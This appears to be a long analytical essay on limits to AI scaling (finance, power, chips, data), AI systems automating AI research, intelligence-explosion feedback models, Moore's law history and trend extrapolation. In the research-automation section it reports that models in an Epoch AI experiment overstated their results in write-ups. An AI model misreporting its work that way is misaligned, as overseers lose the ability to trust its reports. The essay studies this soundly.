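Cash is the nearest limit. Combined investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while their cash from operations has grown by about 23% a year. In June, Epoch AI extrapolated both trends and found that investment would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings to keep increasing investment. Oracle had already passed this point, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. All five remain profitable,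 because accountants deduct the cost of a data centre from profits gradually.

The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion. The consultancy McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, so the total cost could approach $7 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the financing of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was running below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips,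 has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this promise, but they charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, partly because they would be repaid last.

This is good evidence that money was available in 2026, but weaker evidence that it would be available in a downturn, because only 13% of that loan depends solely on Anthropic's credit and the value of the chips. Google similarly guarantees the rent on the data centres. If demand for AI fell, the suppliers would lose sales and have to honour their guarantees at the same time, and they would probably offer fewer new ones. Continued lending depends on revenue, and Anthropic's had passed $47 billion a year by May 2026.

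### Electrical power and building time

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A 2025 study that Human Progress quotes projected that, on existing trends, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. Few places can deliver that much power to one site, but developers can link several sites for one training run and move other work elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users) each took about a third of AI's power, and inference can happen almost anywhere.

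Power seems more likely to delay AI scaling and make it more expensive than to stop it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that AI data centres will use only 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 if current growth continues. The equipment costs more than the electricity that runs it. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, so 9 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $340 billion.

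Epoch AI argues that the growth of compute will slow because larger sites take longer to build. It gives typical waits of six months for an expansion, one to two years for a new data centre and one to three years for a very large one. A company that orders a site three years ahead has to bet on the earnings of models it has not yet trained.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If nobody builds anything larger before then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

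Local opposition could add to the delay. In the *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) notes that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

### Chip supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips reaches customers.

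Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. By 2026 this memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Manufacturers can add capacity for both, and higher prices encourage them to. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

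In May, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page described demand for tokens as growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% during the year. Training therefore competes with serving paying customers for the same chips.

The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than the supply of chips only for a limited time. In 2025 a leading run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. *AI in 2030* projects that this capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year and that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. Capacity would grow 64-fold over those five years, so a leading run of the same length would need about 39% of the world's AI chips in 2030. That is conceivable for a year or two, but two more years of growth at the same pace would take the share past 100%.

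### Human text and its substitutes

Longterm Wiki repeats an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best use of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be to train once on about 300 trillion tokens. That much compute is about 80 times what Grok 4 used, and developers would reach it in early 2028 if training compute grew fivefold a year from July 2025. The constants are unreliable this far beyond the data they were fitted to, and developers who prefer small models trained on more text would run out sooner.

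Developers have several substitutes for new human text. They can reuse old text, though each repetition teaches the model less, or train on images, audio and video. They can also have models write text, or build RL environments. These are sets of problems or simulated workplaces with an automatic way to score the result. The model produces its own training material there by attempting tasks, so compute partly replaces human writing. On this basis, Epoch AI argued in 2025 that human text might run out by 2030 but training data would not.

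The argument is strongest for programming and mathematics, where RL already works best. Where no program can check the answers, a model that trains on its own output can reinforce its mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) still wanted to fund a study of whether scarce data would constrain scaling. The published evidence settles less about data than about the other three limits.

### Two verdicts on the limits

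The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years, concluded on 10 November 2026 that scaling is reaching its limits. According to Constantin, the 12 panellists, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but they now see a shortage of new, high-quality data and think compute for the leading models costs too much. They expect the next phase to depend on cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. They write that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its benefits do not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns.

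Epoch AI reached the opposite conclusion in the 2025 study, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It examined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It thought the events most likely to change the pace were a loss of confidence among investors, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of AI research. In January 2026 it again said the bottlenecks could probably be overcome.

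AI100 and Epoch AI disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Models that reason for longer use more compute on each answer, and training them to do so with RL takes additional compute. AI100's "next phase" is partly a different way of using compute, so it would not necessarily reduce the demand for chips. The panel's point about returns is more serious, because Epoch AI's forecast also depends on AI earning enough to justify the investment.

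Epoch AI's view is also narrower than "scaling will continue". An earlier study, summarised by The Decoder, put the largest feasible training run in 2030 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, limited mainly by power and chips. Epoch AI called its supply estimates conservative. Even so, fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach that figure in early 2029, so growth probably cannot stay at its historical rate for the rest of the decade, even if it continues. Epoch AI also says that nobody can predict from compute alone when AI will match people at every mental task, because nobody knows how much compute that would take.

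### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any change in method that gets the same result from less training compute. Researchers measure it by comparing models from different dates that perform equally well. If a model needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some loss in 2023, and another reaches it with 10²⁴ in 2025, efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. Two models rarely perform exactly equally, so researchers fit a scaling law to many models and allow the compute needed for a given performance to fall over time.

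In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI uses to find the longest useful training run implies nearly the same halving time. Epoch's range for that gain, twofold to sixfold, corresponds to halving times from 12 months down to less than five.

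The average doesn't show where the gains came from. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from the estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient over those 11 years. When they removed innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Published results on other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest appears only at large scale. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute than that of the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, so its advantage widens as training runs grow. Including this effect allowed them to account for a factor of 6,930.

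Some of the measured progress in algorithms would therefore stop if compute stopped growing, so a forecaster cannot treat the two as separate contributions and add them, as Aschenbrenner does when he counts half an order of magnitude a year from each. The finding also counts against Ord's view that better algorithms leave the steepness of the curve unchanged, at least for the largest single improvement in the period.

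### AI systems as AI researchers

People have produced nearly all of this progress, and the number of skilled researchers grows slowly. If AI systems could do the research, the supply of research labor would grow with the number of chips and the ability of the models, and their ability could improve faster than the current trend.

AI already does much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase in code overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In one standard test, the model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster, while Claude Mythos Preview made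 it about 52 times faster.

OpenAI has published a measure closer to whole research tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the figure does not describe research as a whole, and their choices may have changed as they learned what agents could do.

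Agents do worse when nobody has divided the problem into tasks for them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew of the method. In November Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

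Anthropic thinks the remaining gap is in judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It sees signs that this gap is closing too. In 129 research sessions in which a person had taken an unproductive turn, a model judged whether Claude or the person had proposed the better next step. Claude won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, the test shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

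Anthropic also argues that good judgement may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Epoch AI's test is directly relevant, because inventing a training method also takes many rounds of trial and error. The models had the budget for those rounds but still fell far short. Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls because great research judgement cannot come from more compute and data, though it considers this unlikely.

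### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A gives the company twice as much AI research effort from the same chips, and a simple model of what follows is

dA/dt = k × A^(2 − 1/r)

where k sets the initial speed and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows. (Economists have studied the same race in the research effort behind Moore's law.) The model assumes that research needs only researchers. If it also needs large experiments, fixed hardware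 will hold it back even when r is above 1.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way of estimating r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The finding that many efficiency gains depend on scale is an objection to this method. Efficiency has grown partly because companies kept applying new ideas with more compute, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips. The usual estimate of r would then be too high.

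Davidson accepts the objection but argues that the correction is probably small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. If compute is held at the 2025 level, the gain is only 2.5-fold. Those numbers would lower the estimate of r by about a quarter. An r of 1.5 would fall to about 1.1, which is still above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would drop below it.

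Davidson's conclusion depends on his guess that companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between measurements. His reasoning seems right, and it implies that nobody should estimate r from Ho's figures, which cover 11 years of enormous growth in compute. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle this. Until they do, he has answered an objection to an intelligence explosion but hasn't shown that r is above 1.

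The technologist Ramez Naam argues against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the feedback from AI progress to further AI progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If strength means the size of each further gain relative to the gain that caused it, his estimate puts it at 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a 10% improvement would lead to another 2%, then 0.4%, and the total would level off at 12.5%. He argues that returns to research diminish sharply, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

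Spending at OpenAI gives Naam some support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers used had recently been doubling about every month. When inputs grow that fast, efficiency must also grow very fast for r to be high. But agents are only one input, and researchers may be using them freely because they cost the company less than the list price.

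Naam also sees no sign of acceleration, but METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which counts against him on this point. Still, a feedback loop far too weak to sustain itself could produce a single doubling. Naam and Davidson both want better data, and Naam grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Even a strong feedback loop is limited by how long each round takes. With r at 2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after about 20 months, because the later doublings take days, then minutes. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the generation time, the time one round takes, to fall rapidly towards zero. Each round includes designing, training and testing a better system, and training has so far taken weeks or months. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never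 becomes infinite. Such growth would be enough for the safeguards version of the scaling premise. If each round took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold in a year, and people would have 12 rounds to notice and fix a problem.

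## How Moore's law held and then bent

Computer chips, like AI models, have improved exponentially because people kept supplying money, equipment and ideas. Chips have the much longer record, so people on both sides of the argument about AI scaling cite Moore's law as proof, either that exponential improvement can last for decades or that it always ends.

### Moore's two forecasts

A chip holds many components, mostly transistors (tiny electronic switches), on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon and packaging across more of them, but made it more likely that a defect would ruin the whole chip. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had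 been doubling every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, so he was extrapolating twice as far ahead as his data went back. But he also checked that the result was feasible. Manufacturers could already fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 components would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

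The forecast proved accurate. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then divided the growth since 1959 into three sources.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 |
| Finer lines | about 32 |
| Cleverer design, which wasted less of the chip's area | about 100 |
| Together | about 65,000 |

Moore saw no reason for the gains from larger chips and finer lines to slow soon. But designers had little wasted space left to remove, so he expected cleverer design to add at most another factor of four. He predicted that by about 1980 the number of components per chip would double every two years instead of every year. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years, so his prediction was slightly cautious.

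*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick 2006) shows that the record was less regular than it looked. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and nobody was selling any in those years. He also expected growth to slow later than it did. He thought a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would provide the last gains from clever design, but it failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost immediately. The slower rate he predicted was about right. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of transistors on memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

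### Why smaller transistors ran faster

Moore's forecasts concerned only the number of components. Computers also became faster, thanks to a relation now called Dennard scaling. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltages, by the same factor κ:

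- κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area.
- Each transistor can switch κ times as often.
- Each switch takes 1/κ³ of the energy. The energy is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt) and V is the voltage, and both fall to 1/κ of their old values.

The power used per unit of area is the product of the three:

κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical scaling factor κ for one generation of chips, so each generation could have twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, without producing more heat. Dennard and colleagues built transistors one-fifth the usual size and found that they behaved much as predicted.

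They also identified the property that would not scale, which was how steeply leakage current rises as the threshold voltage falls. Leakage is the small current that still flows when a transistor is switched off, and the threshold is the voltage at which it turns on. The rise is exponential, and its steepness depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by almost 50.

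By the early 2000s leakage was using a substantial share of a chip's power. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, explained in 2005 that engineers could no longer lower the threshold, and so had almost stopped lowering the supply voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only to 1/κ, and the power per unit of area becomes

κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ²

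which doubles with every generation. Chips had no room for this. Designers had been doubling clock speeds with each generation instead of raising them by 40%, and power density had already risen 30-fold. *Thermodynamic Computing* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005, when the cost of cooling became a main limit on performance.

### Cores and specialised chips

Clock speeds then stopped rising. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, while Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, runs at 1.83 billion. The H100 still performs 989 trillion operations a second because it carries out about 540,000 in every cycle.

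Manufacturers first responded to the heat problem by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence, n cores speed up the whole by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

a formula known as Amdahl's law. With 64 cores, a program that is 1% sequential runs 39 times faster, but one that is 10% sequential runs only 9 times faster.

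Specialised chips went further by sharing one set of control circuits among many arithmetic units, as *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes. This saves energy and space but narrows what the chip is good for. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among those units, so AI gained far more from specialised chips than most software did.

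In a 2018 talk advertised by O'Reilly, the computer scientist David Patterson said that ordinary processors had improved by only 3% in the previous year, but that he expected chips for machine learning to improve faster than Moore's original yearly doubling. His forecast was too optimistic for computation per dollar, which on AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

### Several trends under one name

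*Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) objects that the popular press calls all of these improvements "Moore's law". Even Intel's *Press Kit* combines two quantities, defining the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The trends slowed at different times.

| Quantity | Earlier pace | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled yearly until the mid-1970s, then about every two years | Gradual; Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014 |
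| Cost per transistor | Fell by 20% to 30% a year | In the 2010s |
| Speed on ordinary programs | Rose by about 50% a year from the mid-1980s | From about 2003, to 3% a year by the late 2010s |
| Computation per unit of energy | Doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 | Every 2.7 years since then |
| Computation per dollar | Rose as transistors became cheaper and faster | In the 2010s for ordinary processors; AI chips still improve quickly |

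Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, attributes the fall in cost per transistor to smaller transistors and larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which manufacturers make chips. Each new generation of manufacturing roughly halved the area of silicon that a transistor needed, while occasional switches to larger wafers kept the cost of processing a given area about the same. The cost per transistor therefore roughly halved with each generation, which is a fall of 21% a year when generations are three years apart and 29% when they are two years apart. After 2014 Intel's next generation took nearly five years, which would reduce the fall to 13% a year even if everything else had stayed the same. The last switch to larger wafers was in about 2002.

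A small change in pace makes a large difference over decades. If the number of components on a chip had doubled every two years from 65,000 in 1975, a chip in 2022 would have had about 770 billion. The H100 has 80 billion, roughly a tenth as many, which corresponds to a doubling every 28 months instead of every 24.

Whether Moore's law has held also depends on which chip one picks. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a chip unveiled in 2024 with 4 trillion transistors, more than the two-year doubling predicts. But that chip takes up most of a wafer, with 57 times the area of an H100 and a slightly lower transistor density.

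### Roadmaps, rivals and research effort

Making a chip requires machines, materials and software from many companies, and a new generation can't start until all of them are ready. In the early 1990s the American research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a roadmap, a shared schedule of what each part of the industry would need to achieve and when. New generations had been arriving every three years, but from the mid-1990s they arrived every two, apparently because of the roadmap, according to Flamm. Some of Intel's acceleration was catching up, since in 1991 it had been three years behind the makers of memory chips.

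Competition kept companies to the schedule. Mollick describes how American manufacturers tried ambitious new techniques for the next memory chip around 1980 and ran late. In earlier years this would have delayed the whole generation of chips, but Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years before the Americans and took control of it. Because rivals in several countries were trying different methods, a problem at one group of companies no longer delayed the whole industry.

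The trend also required more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell steeply, even while the curve stayed smooth. The chip industry made this increase over more than four decades, whereas the cost of a leading AI training run, at its recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, rises 18-fold in a little over two years.

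These figures also bear on whether AI research could sustain itself. Density doubled about 22 times while research effort doubled about four times. The ratio r, the number of doublings in output for each doubling in research effort, was therefore about five, far above the threshold of one for accelerating growth. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but this did not lead to runaway progress because people still did the research and their number grew slowly. AI systems that did the research would remove that limit. But a high r for chips does not show that r is high for algorithms.

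### A regularity that people maintain

The historian Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that Moore's law is a human construct. He says it most resembles economic regularities such as supply and demand, which depend partly on physical scarcity and partly on what people want and expect. If the market for processors had collapsed, manufacturers would have had neither the money nor a reason to keep the trend going. Mody also cites the historian David Brock, who compares Moore's law to an act of Congress because the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to uphold it.

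Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, takes nearly the opposite view, that the pace is inherent in the materials and people can do little to change it. The move from three-year to two-year generations counts against this view, since the materials stayed the same. But agreeing on a roadmap could not make leakage current shrink along with transistors, and successive editions pushed back their targets for transistor gate length by three years and then by five.

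Moore's law is therefore a trend in Popper's sense, but unusually, one of the conditions that sustain it is people's belief in it. Mody notes that even chief executives feel bound by it, because they think their competitors and partners are. The trend is steadier while that belief lasts. AI spending is supported in a similar way, since a developer that stops buying chips expects its rivals to overtake it, and it is similarly vulnerable if investors begin to doubt that the next model will be profitable.

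### How AI scaling compares

| | Moore's law | AI scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | About 60 | About nine for loss and seven for time horizons |
| Orders of magnitude | Nine in components per chip, from 50 to 80 billion | Five in training compute, from GPT-2 to Grok 4; eight in Kaplan's experiments on loss |
| Time per factor of ten | Six to eight years since 1975 | 1.4 years, at fivefold growth in training compute |
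| Who sustains it | Many manufacturers, suppliers, laboratories and governments, for two decades with a formal roadmap | A few developers, with their investors and chip suppliers, and no formal roadmap |
| Known physical limit | About 200 times the energy efficiency of 2023, for ordinary silicon chips | The same limit on its chips; a floor of unknown height for loss; no known ceiling for ability |
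| What replaced the failed part | Cores and specialised chips, when clock speeds stalled | RL and longer reasoning, when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell |

AI has covered five orders of magnitude about five times as fast as chips did, so there has been far less time to see whether the trend survives recessions, changes of technology or the loss of a leading company. The trend also relies on fewer organisations, so the failure of any one would matter more.

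Ho and colleagues estimated the physical limit by adding up the least energy a silicon chip could use to switch its transistors, charge its wires and make up for leakage. They aimed only to get within a factor of ten. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would take about 21 years to become 200 times more efficient. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases 200-fold in just over three years, so money and electricity will constrain developers long before this limit does. The limit assumes that circuits lose the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, might exceed it, but they would require a substantial redesign.

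The table omits another parallel between the two histories. Dennard scaling, like a scaling law for loss, relates quantities that engineers can set and measure. Moore's law, like the growth of training compute, describes what people did year after year. Dennard scaling was much more law-like than Moore's law, with a derivation and experimental tests, but it failed first. Its derivation did show in 1974 what would eventually go wrong. Nobody has a comparable derivation for AI, so a failure of its scaling laws might come with less warning.

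### Whether every exponential ends

Horowitz and colleagues repeat the saying that no exponential can last forever. This is true of anything that uses up physical resources, but it doesn't help predict when growth will end. In the late 1970s, many engineers expected photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, to become useless by the mid-1980s. Some companies developed expensive alternatives, but manufacturers still use photolithography. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes other limits that engineers got around, though Markov cautions that trouble with new technologies may be a sign of limits nobody has yet identified.

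Components per chip increased more than a billionfold while people were predicting the end of Moore's law. The saying is therefore a weak objection to the scaling premise unless AI progress ends below the danger threshold, and it gives no reason to expect that. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that extend today's rate for decades.

Moore's approach in 1975 is a better guide than the saying. He predicted the size of a break in the trend before it happened by separating the trend into its sources and asking which one was running out. If we break down the growth in training compute the same way, longer training runs seem likely to stop contributing first, and rising spending some years later.

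### Whether users noticed

Processor speed on ordinary programs rose by about 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, 12% a year until 2015, and 3% a year after that. By 2018 processors were about nine times faster than in 2003. At the earlier 50% a year, they would have been about 440 times faster. People also take this history as reassurance that AI will keep improving, because part of Moore's law failed and computer users hardly noticed. Phones, graphics and online services did keep getting better, but users compare a new computer with their old one, not with the one they would have had if the trend had continued.

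Programmers noticed sooner, because they had to rewrite their software to use several cores, and some programs could not be divided among cores at all. How well multiple cores replaced rising clock speeds depended on the task.

A similar shift has already happened in AI, when RL kept OpenAI's models improving while their pretraining loss barely fell. But RL helps most with tasks whose answers a program can check, much as extra cores help most with tasks that can be split into parts. If pretraining stalled again, abilities that a program can test might keep improving quickly while others lagged. How much that would delay a catastrophe depends on which abilities the catastrophe requires.

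## How well other technology trends could be extrapolated

Beyond Moore's law, researchers have tested extrapolation on the records of dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, by checking how well the early part of each record would have predicted the rest.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he studied cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, not better designs. Other researchers found the same pattern in many products, and it became known as Wright's law, or the experience curve:

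c = a × Q^(−w)

Here c is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative output (everything produced so far), and a and w are fitted constants. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Time does not appear in this formula. But suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g:

Q = Q₀ × e^(gt)

Substituting this into Wright's law gives

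c = a × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

so the cost falls exponentially over time at the rate wg. If w is 0.32 and cumulative output grows by 30% a year, the cost falls by about 8% a year. A chart of cost against time then looks the same as it would under a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year however much anyone produces. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

The two rules make different predictions only when the growth rate of cumulative output changes. If that rate fell from 30% to 5% a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 1.6% a year, while the generalised Moore's law would still predict 8%.

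### Replaying old forecasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies. They tested six rules by hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data up to a past date and checking its forecasts against later data. Epoch AI tested its eight curves for AI ability the same way.

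Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which made the two rules nearly equivalent, as Sahal had predicted. A rule based only on each year's output did worse over short periods. A rule that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules.

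*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested 51 products and also found that the two rules performed similarly. The test favoured Wright's law because it used companies' actual later output, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The paper also cites evidence against a simple reading of the law. In some fields, costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially, and the causation can run the other way, since lower prices increase sales.

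These tests therefore cannot show whether costs fall because time passes or because people put in effort. The same problem affects AI. Spending and ability have grown together, so we cannot tell from the record of ability over time how much progress would slow if spending levelled off.

Wright's law is also hard to apply to AI directly. A forecaster would have to choose a unit of output and decide whether reasoning models build on experience from earlier models or start a new curve. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with equipment that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. For young technologies, the rate of learning is very uncertain or impossible to measure, and forecasts depend on whether experience with one variant carries over to others.

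### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of an extrapolation should be. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from the higher cost, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old line.

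A forecaster measures the average change over the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. If the forecaster knows K, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. Doubling the length of the record halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

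To test this, Farmer and Lafond gathered data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made 6,391 forecasts of past costs, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only six years of earlier data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the data well.

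Longer records gave better forecasts. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few records were long enough to test this. Some technologies' trends broke, which added to the errors, but not often or severely enough to make extrapolation useless. These results are better evidence for extrapolation than Moore's law alone.

### The formula applied to AI

METR's time horizon is a suitable trend to try this on, because its logarithm has risen in a roughly straight line. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

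- The horizon follows a random walk with drift in yearly steps. The drift comes from the 196-day doubling time since 2019 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which is equivalent to growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, or 1.29 on a logarithmic scale.
- The record contains seven yearly changes, from 2019 to 2026, so m is 7.
- The horizon was exactly 16 hours in May 2026, although METR gave that figure only as a minimum.
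- Shocks in different years are independent. Farmer and Lafond's correction for related shocks would increase the standard deviation of the forecast by between a fifth and a third.
- K is either 0.61 or 1.00. Seven changes are too few to measure it well, so these values come from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, and they fitted two curves to this relation, which give these two values at a drift of 1.29. Both values are extrapolations, because the fastest technology in the sample, genome sequencing, had a drift of only 0.84.

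The table gives the central forecast and the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, in hours of human work.

| Date | Central forecast | 95% range if K is 0.61 | 95% range if K is 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 (two years) | 210 | 31 to 1,400 | 9 to 4,900 |
| May 2031 (five years) | 10,000 | 310 to 340,000 | 33 to 3.2 million |
| May 2036 (ten years) | 6.5 million | 18,000 to 2.3 billion | 410 to 100 billion |

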